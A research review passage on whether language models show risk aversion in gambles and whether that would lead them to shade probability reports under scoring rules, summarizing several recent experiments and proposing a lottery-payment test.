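A risk-averse person hedges their probability reports because they will accept a lower average payoff for more certainty. A language model could hedge for the same reason only if it were also willing to make that trade. Researchers test this by offering models gambles with known odds, as economists do with people. Most of the models tested lean toward caution in at least some settings, but how much depends on the model, the wording and the stakes. Several recent models mostly pick the option with the higher average payoff.

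### Reading a risk attitude from a portfolio choice

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B. Each prompt gave both portfolios' expected annual returns and standard deviations, which measure how much the returns vary. The model had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first.

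A language model answers by computing a number, called a logit, for every word or symbol that could come next. At the standard setting, the odds of answering A instead of B are e raised to the gap between their logits. The gap shows how strongly a model favours one portfolio, which a single answer cannot show. Buchanan and Foster could read the logits of seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. For five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Buchanan and Foster asked each question 20 times and estimated the odds from the answers.

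They then assumed that the logit gap is proportional to the difference in the portfolios' utility, with

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A model that cares only about the average return has a β of zero, and a risk-averse one has a positive β. A regression shows how much the logit gap changes with μ and how much with μ² + σ². Minus the ratio of the second effect to the first is β.

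All twelve estimates of β were positive, ranging from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. The estimate was 0.007 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.005 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. If one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10% and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%, the formula gives the riskier one a higher value when β is below about 0.0066. Qwen3 8B should therefore choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 8B the safer one.

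### Order, irrelevant options and wording

Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk when one was available, and the models' preferences were rarely circular. The models did much worse on changes that shouldn't have affected their choices. When Buchanan and Foster listed the same portfolio as both lettered options, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 chose the same letter almost every time.

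Buchanan and Foster write that this effect of position has no economic consequence, because the two portfolios are identical. But their counts for the open-weight models show that position also affects choices between portfolios that differ. They asked each question twice, swapping the portfolios' positions the second time. The models chose the same position both times in 14% of cases when one portfolio offered more return for more risk, and in 42% when the two were about equally attractive.

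Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others should not change a model's odds of choosing one of those two over the other. It changed the odds for every model, least for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and most for Gemma 4. Gemma 4's average score on this test was 0.12 out of 1. For a single comparison, that score means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

Averaging over the two orders removes the effect of position from β, but not the effect of wording. When the prompt gave the same numbers in a more compact layout, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is close to risk neutral. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, while Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Four models also repeated the task with written reasoning. All four were still risk averse, but β fell for two and rose for two.

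### Training a model to a chosen risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give it a chosen risk attitude. For each training question, they calculated the logit gap that a target β would produce and penalised the model for missing it. They added penalties for favouring a particular answer letter and for reacting to a worse third option.

On new questions, the model trained toward a β of 0.0001 had an estimated β of 0.000087, and the model trained toward 0.0045 had an estimated β of 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals. Based on their standard errors, neither does, but the misses are too small to matter in practice. Both trained models also split their answers almost evenly between identical portfolios. Adding a worse third option affected the nearly risk-neutral model slightly less than the original model, but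 affected the more risk-averse model more.

So a developer can set a model's risk attitude, at least for portfolio choices. Buchanan and Foster did not test whether the trained models' new attitude would carry over to other tasks, such as reporting probabilities.

### Recent models and expected value

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an imaginary currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They estimated the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but the estimate for a model that maximises its average winnings is about 9.5 if it prefers a sure 10 to the gamble and the gamble to a sure 9. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

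Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, also found that most models prefer certainty when a gamble's average payoff equals the sure amount. They gave nine models choices between sure amounts and even-odds gambles, with gains and losses of up to £12. Five took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. When the two were equal, eight of the nine took the gamble 11% to 38% of the time. The ninth, GPT-4o mini, took more than half of the gambles even when their average was lower than the sure amount.

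A preference for certainty that only matters when average scores are tied would not cause hedging under the quadratic rule, because the honest report always has the highest average score. A slightly stronger preference could cause some hedging, and the token test is too coarse to rule it out. A model willing to give up nearly a tenth of the gamble's average payoff for certainty would still choose the gamble over a certain 9 tokens, and so would appear risk-neutral.

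Marks and Vollberg found little loss aversion in language models. The models weighted losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times as heavily as gains, while people weight them about twice as heavily. Most models rated gains as more intense than equal losses when they rated how each outcome would feel on its own, but their choices showed little of this asymmetry.

Training in step-by-step reasoning seems to strongly affect how a model chooses between gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, varying the order, the wording and whether the outcomes were gains or losses. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of a player who always maximises the average payoff. For the leading conversational models the correlation was below 0.5, and the order of the options strongly affected their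 answers. A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models, but the ordinary chat version did not.

Better arithmetic can explain part of this. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, since both make the averages easier to compare. But most older models could calculate the average correctly and still chose against it because of something in the scenario. Newer models more often ignored the scenario. Among answers that followed the average, 35% of GPT-4o's and 93% of GPT-5.6's never engaged with the scenario.

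This helps explain why Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in every model. They asked for an immediate answer, which left no room for written arithmetic, and they asked about investments. In the benchmark, a pension fund's choice of investment was the only realistic scenario that made both GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash strongly risk averse. Many of the models Buchanan and Foster tested were also older or smaller.

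The trend toward neutrality has exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were more cautious than their predecessors on purely numerical gambles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the realistic scenarios. It was also the least stable of the four leading models tested for stability. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were shown together or separately. Mikaelson and colleagues nevertheless call it the most stable in their text.

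The benchmark counts some choices as risk-averse that have little connection to the shape of a utility function. In one scenario, an AI system could be sure of making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or gamble on making either 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the sure option and explained that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. If the explanation is accurate, the model did not consider more independent decisions a better outcome, so the choice is not evidence of how it would trade a higher average score for a more certain one.

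### Stakes and beneficiaries

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the size of the stakes, using gambles with equal chances of paying 50% or 150% of their average value. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of the average for certainty when the average was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 went from nothing to about 8% over the same range, while Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. Armantier and Treich found a similar rise in caution among people in Burkina Faso, but they paid real money, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues changed only the number in the prompt.

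Some models chose more cautiously for a person than for themselves. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.76 when choosing for a person, and Opus 5 switched at 9.10 and 7.98. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that such models may be allowing for people's usual caution. GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two others made no such distinction. Telling a model that its tokens would determine how much money a person received, or how much computing power an AI received, usually made the model more cautious when it had a reliable effect.

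### Models that bet almost everything

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results, since it describes three of the five models it tested as strongly risk seeking. In the game the models played, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player saw how many boxes were each colour, guessed the colour of the box with the coin, and bet 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% on average whatever the odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually less than 30%.

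Li and colleagues prompted the models to maximise their points, and every bet on the more common colour was favourable. With six red boxes and four blue ones, each point bet on red gains 0.2 points on average. A player who cares only about the average should therefore bet the maximum every time. Li and colleagues use this strategy as their benchmark for optimal play.

The label "risk seeking" comes from the utility function fitted to the models' bets, which is based on the logarithm of the player's points. A player with plain logarithmic utility would bet about 20% of their points when the boxes are split six to four, and about 80% when they are split nine to one. A risk-neutral player would bet more than this, and so appears risk seeking by comparison. The game can't separate risk-neutral players from risk-seeking ones, because both should bet the maximum. The results for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1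 therefore fit the later finding that reasoning models maximise the average payoff, while the smaller bets of the other three models suggest some caution.

### From gambles to scores

To predict how a model would report under a scoring rule, we need a utility function that applies to scores. We can get one from the token gambles if we assume power utility, u(x) = xᵃ. The choices this function predicts don't depend on units, so it doesn't matter how many tokens a score of 1 is worth.

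GPT-4.1 treated a sure 7.57 tokens as equal to a 50% chance of 20. This means that 7.57ᵃ is half of 20ᵃ, so a = log(0.5)/log(7.57/20), or about 0.71. For a belief of 0.75, the condition for the best report under the quadratic rule then becomes

r/(1 − r) = 3 × (S₀/S₁)^0.29,

where S₁ is the score if the event happens and S₀ the score if it doesn't. The solution is a report of about 0.71. Because even a neutral model scores 9.5 instead of 10 on the token test, we might add half a token to GPT-4.1's switching point, which raises the prediction to 0.72.

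The table applies the same calculation to other results from the benchmark. It treats models that scored 9.5 as neutral.

| Model and gamble | Result | Exponent a | Predicted report for a belief of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, tokens | Switches at 7.57 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6, tokens | Switches at about 9.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6, average of $10 million | Gives up 8% | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, tokens | Switches at about 9.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
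| Claude Sonnet 5, average of $10 | Gives up 10% | 0.26 | 0.67 |

The predicted report for Sonnet 5 changes from honest to noticeably shaded when the gamble is in dollars instead of tokens. Predictions also depend on the shape of the utility function. With exponential utility, the same switching point for GPT-4.1 would predict a report of 0.68 if a perfect score were worth 20 tokens, and almost 0.75 if it were worth one. We can't determine from the token test which is right.

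The β from the portfolio task can't be converted to apply to scores, because it applies to annual returns in percent and nobody knows what return a score of 1 corresponds to. If a score of 1 corresponds to a 1% return, even Ministral should report almost exactly 0.75. If it corresponds to a 100% return, Ministral's fitted utility peaks at a score of about 0.44, so the model should prefer that score to any higher one.

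Ge and colleagues also estimate power-utility exponents, but these are too uncertain to use. They fitted the exponents jointly with probability weighting and warn against treating the results as precise. For the same human choices, the exponent was 0.87 in one version of their model and 0.04 in another. The exponent for GPT-5.1 was also 0.87 when the prompt listed the odds, even though its choices came close to maximizing the average payoff.

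We can use the loss-aversion estimates only if we know which scores a model would regard as losses. If its starting point is the score of 0.75 that a report of 0.5 guarantees, the highest estimate, 1.59, predicts a report of 0.65 for a belief of 0.75. If it starts from zero, no score is a loss and it should report 0.75. The gains and losses in Marks and Vollberg's gambles were explicit, so the results can't show which starting point a model would use for a score.

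A score in a prompt is probably more like a token than a dollar, since neither a score nor a token can buy anything. If so, risk aversion should make recent reasoning models shade their reports only a little, and somewhat more if the prompt says that a person earns real money from the score. But choosing the best report is harder than comparing a sure amount with a coin flip, so a model that answers immediately may fall back on a cautious default, as the models in the portfolio task perhaps did.

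The findings on position and wording may matter more for scoring rules than the estimated risk attitudes do. Irrelevant details had the most influence when two options were about equally good, and under the quadratic rule many reports have almost the same expected score as the honest one. Reordering the options or rewording the question could therefore easily move a report by more than the few points that risk aversion predicts for GPT-4.1.

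A more direct test would let models choose among the pairs of payments that a scoring rule generates, without asking for a probability. It would avoid having to convert tokens or investment returns into scores. Sonnemans and Offerman did this with people, but none of these five experiments with models included it.

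## Language models told how their reports will be scored

Several researchers have put scoring rules into prompts, mostly to study something other than hedging. The study by Sun and colleagues, which stated the quadratic rule in its prompt, most closely resembles the experiments that give people an induced probability. Several reasoning models answered accurately enough to rule out strong risk aversion, but the prompt also told them that honesty was the best policy.

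### A known probability and a quadratic rule

In the simplest version of the test by Sun and colleagues, the model gets only the outcomes of 50 past cases. If 36 were positive, the probability for a new case is 0.72. In the next version, each case also has one yes-or-no feature, and the model has to count only the 50 cases that match the new one. Sun and colleagues used 49 probabilities, from 0.02 to 0.98. The model answered five times for each, with the cases in a different order every time, and they averaged the five reports.

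In separate conversations, the same model decided whether to label the new case positive. The prompt gave the penalties for the two mistakes, which always added up to 10. For example, if the penalty is 7 for a false positive and 3 for a missed positive, the positive label has the lower average penalty when the probability that the case is positive is above 0.7. Nine pairs of penalties gave nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9.

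Regret is the extra expected loss from a decision compared with the best one. Sun and colleagues split it into belief loss, the regret from acting on the model's reported probability, and a remainder that arises when the model's decisions differ from those its report implies. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort had zero regret at every threshold, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort.

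A report can be inexact and still have zero regret. If the true probability is 0.72, any report between 0.70 and 0.80 leads to the same nine decisions. But a model with square-root utility would report about 0.67, and anyone acting on that number would choose the wrong label at the 0.7 threshold. The table shows the cases above 0.5 where shading is easiest to detect. The last column assumes power utility, u(x) = xᵃ, where a = 1 means no risk aversion and lower values mean more risk aversion.

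| True probability | Best report with square-root utility | Lowest report with no regret | Lowest a with no regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.515 | 0.50 | Any |
| 0.62 | 0.591 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.72 | 0.669 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.82 | 0.755 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.92 | 0.857 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

A model needs an exponent of at least 0.87 to pass in every row. At 0.87, it would report about 0.73 for a belief of 0.75, so shading of up to two percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The exponent of 0.71 that fits GPT-4.1's choices between gambles would have produced regret in three of the five rows, although Sun and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1. The results also rule out a loss-averse reporter who answers 0.5 for every belief between one third and two thirds, because that reporter would answer 0.5 when the true probability was 0.62, which is above the 0.6 threshold.

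### Honest for which reason?

These accurate reports are hard to interpret because the prompt included the advice that honesty gives the highest expected score. A risk-averse reader who understood "expected" would still have a reason to shade their report, but a model could follow the advice and ignore the formula. Danz and colleagues got the most truthful reports from people when they gave a similar assurance without any figures.

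To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to ask the same questions with no scoring rule, and again with the rule but without the advice. Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt with no scoring rule, but they used it to train and evaluate two smaller models, so it can't serve as a control for the larger ones.

In the version with three features, Qwen 3.6 35B without reasoning had a belief loss (the loss from its reports) of only 0.017 of the largest possible cost, but its decisions added another 0.131. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had a milder form of the same problem. Even when the prompt supplied the probability and left out the evidence, it picked the label with the lower expected cost only 87.7% of the time, compared with 100% at medium reasoning effort. So a model can report a fairly accurate probability while handling stated costs badly, which makes it less likely that its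 accuracy comes from working out which report earns the most.

### Larger tables and the wrong frequency

Every model made some errors when the cases had three or five features. Most of these errors have a simpler explanation than hedging, even though a harder problem leaves more room for caution.

Sun and colleagues built the tables so that the true probability depends only on how many features a case has, not which ones, but the prompt doesn't mention this. A model that looks only for past cases with exactly the same features will therefore use fewer rows and get a different frequency. For example, if there are five features and a new case has two of them, about five rows match it exactly, while 50 rows have any two features.

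Sun and colleagues recalculated regret using the exact-match frequency as the correct answer. The table gives belief loss under both standards, as a share of the largest possible cost. The exact-match figures come from subtracting their reported changes, so they may be off by 0.001.

| Model and reasoning effort | 3 features, true probability | 3 features, exact match | 5 features, true probability | 5 features, exact match |
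|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.054 |

With three features, the first four models seem to have counted exact matches and reported what they found. With five features, this method still accounts for most of the belief loss of three of those models.

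Gemini 3.5 Flash is the exception, because it made better decisions than its reports implied, as a model should if it hedges its reports but decides according to its beliefs. With five features, its decisions had a total regret of only about 0.004 by the exact-match standard, while its reports had a belief loss of 0.024. Hedging is still an unlikely cause, because the gap was absent with three features, where the scoring rule was the same. The model may have allowed for the small number of matching rows when it estimated a probability, but not when it chose a label. The direction of its errors would help to settle this, but regret and squared error don't record direction.

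### Adding a scoring rule to an ordinary question

Unlike Sun and colleagues, Yamin and colleagues included a prompt with no scoring rule, but the models couldn't simply calculate the probabilities their questions asked for. They asked four models how likely patients were to have a condition, for example structural heart disease given the patient's age, sex and heart readings. In one prompt, they asked only for the probability. In another, they first told the model that its accuracy would be measured by mean squared error, the squared gap between the estimate and the outcome. They asked for its best estimate but didn't tell it that honesty was the best strategy.

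The table averages the results over four medical tasks. The first column of figures is the standard deviation of repeated answers to the plain prompt, a measure of ordinary variation. The other columns give the root-mean-square shift in reports when the prompt announced a scoring rule. The absolute-error results come from an earlier version of the paper.

| Model | Variation between repeats | Shift with squared error | Shift with absolute error |
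|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.1100 | 0.1084 | 0.1068 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.0889 | 0.0700 | 0.0634 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0905 | 0.0945 | 0.0955 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0965 | 0.2182 | 0.2172 |

Telling GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 that their reports would be scored by squared error changed the reports about as much as asking the same question again. For Llama 4 Scout, the notice changed reports more than twice as much as asking again. On the diabetes questions, Llama's answers varied by 0.04 when the question was repeated and shifted by 0.25 when the notice was added.

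The comparison with repeats makes the stable models look slightly more stable than they are. The earlier version describes the shift as a difference between averages over repeated answers, and averages vary less than single answers. With five answers on each side, chance alone would produce a shift of about 0.056 for GPT-5 at high effort. The observed shift of 0.070 is consistent with a real change of about 0.04, not far below the 0.056 that square-root utility would produce at a belief of 0.75.

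These figures don't show which way the reports moved, because squaring removes the sign. A model that moved every report 0.1 toward 0.5 would get the same result as one that moved half of them up by 0.1 and the other half down by 0.1. Yamin and colleagues give no signed average, although they could calculate one from the same answers.

The absolute-error prompt is a better test of whether models respond to the formula. Absolute error is the rule without squares, written as a loss, so it rewards reports of 0 or 1. If a model's ordinary reports were spread evenly from 0 to 1, moving them to 0 or 1 would shift them by about 0.29. GPT-5's reports at high effort shifted by 0.063. Unless its reports were already close to 0 or 1, it didn't exploit the rule, perhaps because the prompt also included a request for its best probability estimate.

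Llama's two shifts are almost the same size, but they could be in opposite directions, toward 0.5 under one rule and away from it under the other. It is more likely that Llama reacts to any notice placed before the question, because a third notice, which told models to use Bayesian reasoning and didn't mention scores, shifted its reports by 0.27.

### Small models and a stated threshold

A quadratic score is equivalent to a combination of simple bets at every threshold between 0 and 1. A model that can't follow a scoring rule at one threshold is therefore unlikely to respond sensibly to a quadratic score. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested one-threshold rules on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

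Moon's prompts used a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. For each trivia question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining to answer earns a fixed amount t. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. Declining guarantees a score, as a report of 0.5 does under the quadratic rule, so a risk-averse model is likely to decline too often.

The models declined too often only when Moon added a line telling them to reply with just an answer or "I abstain". When t was 0.75, they declined 20% of the questions on average without that line and 91% with it. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them decline more, but the rate fell by 5.5 percentage points without the line and by 0.8 points with it.

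Adding the same line changed the models' error from answering too often to answering too rarely. Without it, all 12 models answered so many questions wrongly at t = 0.75 that they would have scored higher by always declining. With it, at t = 0.5, they answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. A separate procedure that used the models' own confidence, recalibrated with known answers, would have answered 46% and scored better. A researcher who tested only one of these prompts could have called the models reckless or risk averse, depending on the prompt. Even with no scoring rule in the prompt, the added line raised the share of declined questions from 4% to 54%.

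Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it. If that probability is 70%, the model should give the answer when t is 0.5 and decline when t is 0.9. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring t, the 12 models averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt left out the trivia question and posed the problem abstractly. Part of the failure occurred because some models relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability.

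Larger models do somewhat better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 with the stated probability, although raising t barely changed how often they declined ordinary questions. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored below a model that always declines, so they were answering too often. Risk aversion would have made them answer less often, though overconfidence could have outweighed it.

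### Imaginary coins and other stated rewards

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, compared forecasts made with and without bets in a fictional currency. Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predicted whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition the forecasters only said yes or no. In the other they started with a million "LLMCoin", bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, and tried to finish with as many as possible.

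The predictions were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.089). The betting models did worse in the first of four rounds and better in the other three. They also had to rate each prediction with a number and saw their balance after every round. Either of these could have affected their accuracy, whether or not the coins gave them an incentive.

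The size of the bets was a good guide to confidence. Bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, and 168 of the 170 bets of at least 40,000 coins were right. A model could produce this pattern without valuing the coins if it treats the stake as a scale for expressing certainty.

The bets are weaker evidence about risk aversion. A player who cared only about the average payoff would have bet the maximum of 100,000 coins on each of the ten surest predictions, using up the starting balance. The models spread their coins much more widely, but that may be because they had trouble ranking 150 predictions in a round. In the first round, Qwen bet a single coin on every prediction in one run and doubled its balance in another run with the same instructions. Todasco had only three runs per model, too few to say which was typical.

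Other experiments suggest that the promise of a reward does little by itself. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), offering money changed most models' accuracy by no more than two correct answers in 20, and the same model often did better on one task and worse on another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that telling models they were graded had no effect in any of four tasks unless the payoffs or decision rule also changed. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models did no better work when offered outcomes they had ranked highly than when offered outcomes they had ranked low. The researchers turned reasoning on in one task, and the result was the same.

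There are small exceptions. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a prompt about money lowered a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average performance score from 5.11 to 5.01. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing the payment scheme from a set of risky choices barely affected how consistent a GPT model was, but that multiplying the stakes made a Qwen model less consistent.

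These results concern effort and consistency, but a model could also treat a scoring rule as a mathematical exercise, without being motivated by the reward. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they don't. When reasoning was on and the payoffs favoured one action, Gemma 4 made the same choice in all 40 replies for 65 of 72 versions of the prompt. Two other models, which answered immediately, showed no clear response to the size of their own prize. If this carries over to scoring rules, reasoning models are most likely to react to the formula, and a model that reasons well and maximises its average score will report honestly.

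### A test of lottery payment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used lottery payment with language models, so the most useful comparison is missing. If a model shades its reports when the quadratic score is an amount of money but not when it is a chance of winning a prize, risk aversion becomes a much better explanation than a general habit of caution.

An experiment could vary four things independently:

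- **Payment.** The prompt offers no payment, points, money, or a chance of winning a fixed prize. The last three all use the quadratic rule.
- **Probability.** The prompt describes a bag of black and white chips and asks for the chance of drawing black. In half of the trials it states the percentage, and in the other half the model has to count.
- **Stakes.** The largest payment, or the prize, is $1, $10 or $1,000, with matching numbers of points.
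- **Advice.** The prompt either says that an honest report gives the best expected result or leaves this out.

It is better to ask a model about the colour of a chip than about a patient's illness. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that lottery payment still assumes people value the prize equally whatever the outcome of the event they are predicting. A model that treats illness as a bad outcome might not satisfy this assumption in a medical question, but it has no obvious reason to value the prize differently depending on the colour of a chip.

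The main measure should be how far the report moves from the true probability toward 0.5, with movement away from 0.5 counted as negative. Half of the prompts should ask about white chips, so that a habit of giving low numbers isn't mistaken for shading. Each condition also needs many wordings, because wording had larger effects in Moon's experiment than the stated threshold did. If answers vary as much as GPT-5's did on the medical questions, detecting an average shift of 0.02 would take roughly 320 answers per condition. Answers about a stated percentage should vary much less.

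Adding the rule without squares, which rewards exaggeration, would test whether the model responds to the formula at all. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the true probability is 0.75 and the advice is left out.

| Explanation | No payment | Quadratic, up to $1 | Quadratic, up to $10 | Chance of a $10 prize | Rule without squares, up to $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
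| Risk aversion, square-root utility | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Risk aversion, exponential utility | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Imitates human participants | Slightly below 0.75 | Below 0.75 | Further below | Below 0.75, but less than for money | Often 1 |
| Misreads the rule by weighting both outcomes equally | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Any report |
| Indifferent to payment | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

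The exponential row uses u(x) = −e^(−x), with x in dollars. Points should have the same effect as money if the model's risk attitude applies to any number it is trying to increase, and no effect if the attitude is specific to money. A model indifferent to payment may still give a cautious answer such as 0.7, but it should give that answer in every column.

Imitation is the hardest explanation to test, because a model's training text includes both accounts of experiments in which people shaded their reports and textbooks that explain why honest reporting is optimal. A model that imitates participants should shade more when the prompt shows how the payments or chances of winning change with each report, as people did in Danz and colleagues' experiment. It might also shade more if the prompt asks it to answer as a student in a laboratory. If a model instead repeats the textbook answer, it should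 report honestly under the quadratic rule and may do badly under an unfamiliar one.

The advice helps to separate the other explanations. A model that had misread the rule by averaging the two payments should start reporting honestly once the advice corrects the mistake. But the advice gives a risk-averse model no new reason to be honest, because such a model isn't trying to maximise the expected payment. If the advice stops a model from shading its reports when it is paid in money, the model probably either misread the rule or is following instructions. Asking it to calculate the payments for a few reports would show whether it understood the rule.

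Shading under lottery payment could still have more than one cause. A model might dislike having unequal chances of winning in the two outcomes, as one of Danz and colleagues' participants apparently did. The experimenter could test this by stating the overall chance of winning for each possible report. The experimenter could also let the model choose directly among the pairs of payments or chances. The problem is in how the model handles the gamble if it chooses a pair that is too equal, and in its reporting if it chooses the best pair but still reports 0.65.

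If ordinary models reported 0.75 in every condition except the rule without squares, we would want to know whether the test could have detected risk aversion. An experimenter could find out by using Buchanan and Foster's method to train one copy of a model to be risk averse in choices between sums of money and another to be risk neutral, then giving both the scoring rules. If the risk-averse copy shades its reports when the reward is money but not when it is a chance of a prize, the test can detect risk aversion. If it reports honestly in both cases, its attitude to gambles doesn't carry over to probability reports, and we can't predict whether a model will hedge by measuring that attitude.

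## Moderate and extreme forecasts by language models, and training on scores

Researchers usually ask language models for probabilities without mentioning any payment. If models were generally cautious, these reports would be too close to 0.5. Some are, but many are too extreme, and the same model can err in different directions on different tasks. Developers can train a model on the scores its reports receive. In theory this rewards honesty, but a common step in the training procedure can push reports to 0 or 1.

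### Forecasts and confidence when nothing is at stake

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 0.7 chance happen about 70% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping similar forecasts and averaging the sizes of the gaps between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. This average, the expected calibration error, has no sign, so an error of 0.10 could come from a forecaster who is too sure or one who is not sure enough.

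For real events, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that language models were overconfident on 300 prediction-market questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 69.3% of its answers right and a calibration error of 0.120. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort did worst, with 65.3% right and an error of 0.395. That error is oddly large, because a model with the same accuracy that always claimed complete certainty would have a calibration error of only 0.347. Its Brier score would also be 0.347, but GPT-5.2's was 0.433. This could have happened if GPT-5.2 was surer of its wrong answers than of its right ones, or if the scoring sometimes treated confidence in a "no" as the probability of a "yes".

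*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in football forecasts by seven model versions, but it checked the calibration of the models' averaged forecasts. Averaging makes forecasts less extreme, so the individual models may still have been overconfident.

Models' confidence in their own answers varies just as much. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact wording of famous books, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and book wording, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable facts.

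On the unknowable questions, models tended to report a 25% chance of being right, the same as for a blind guess, although they were right more often than that. This underconfidence differs from the shading toward 0.5 that risk aversion would produce. If a model had a 40% chance of being right, risk aversion would move its report up from 0.40, not down to 0.25.

Models can be extremely overconfident when they predict what they can achieve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model picked open mathematical conjectures and estimated its chance of resolving each one. The estimates averaged 0.617, but it resolved only 9 of 87. Answering 0.5 every time would have given it a better Brier score. The estimates were still useful for ranking. When a conjecture the model resolved was paired with one it didn't, the resolved one had the higher estimate about 71%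 of the time.

Models also give overly narrow ranges when they estimate quantities, whereas a cautious reporter would give wider ones. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the share of people with a health condition, and for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

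In 2024, *Evaluating language models as risk scores* used US census data to compare base models, trained only to continue text, with models further trained to follow instructions. In multiple-choice answers, the base models were underconfident and the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Asking the instruction-tuned models to state a probability instead made them much better calibrated.

### Pushing forecasts outward

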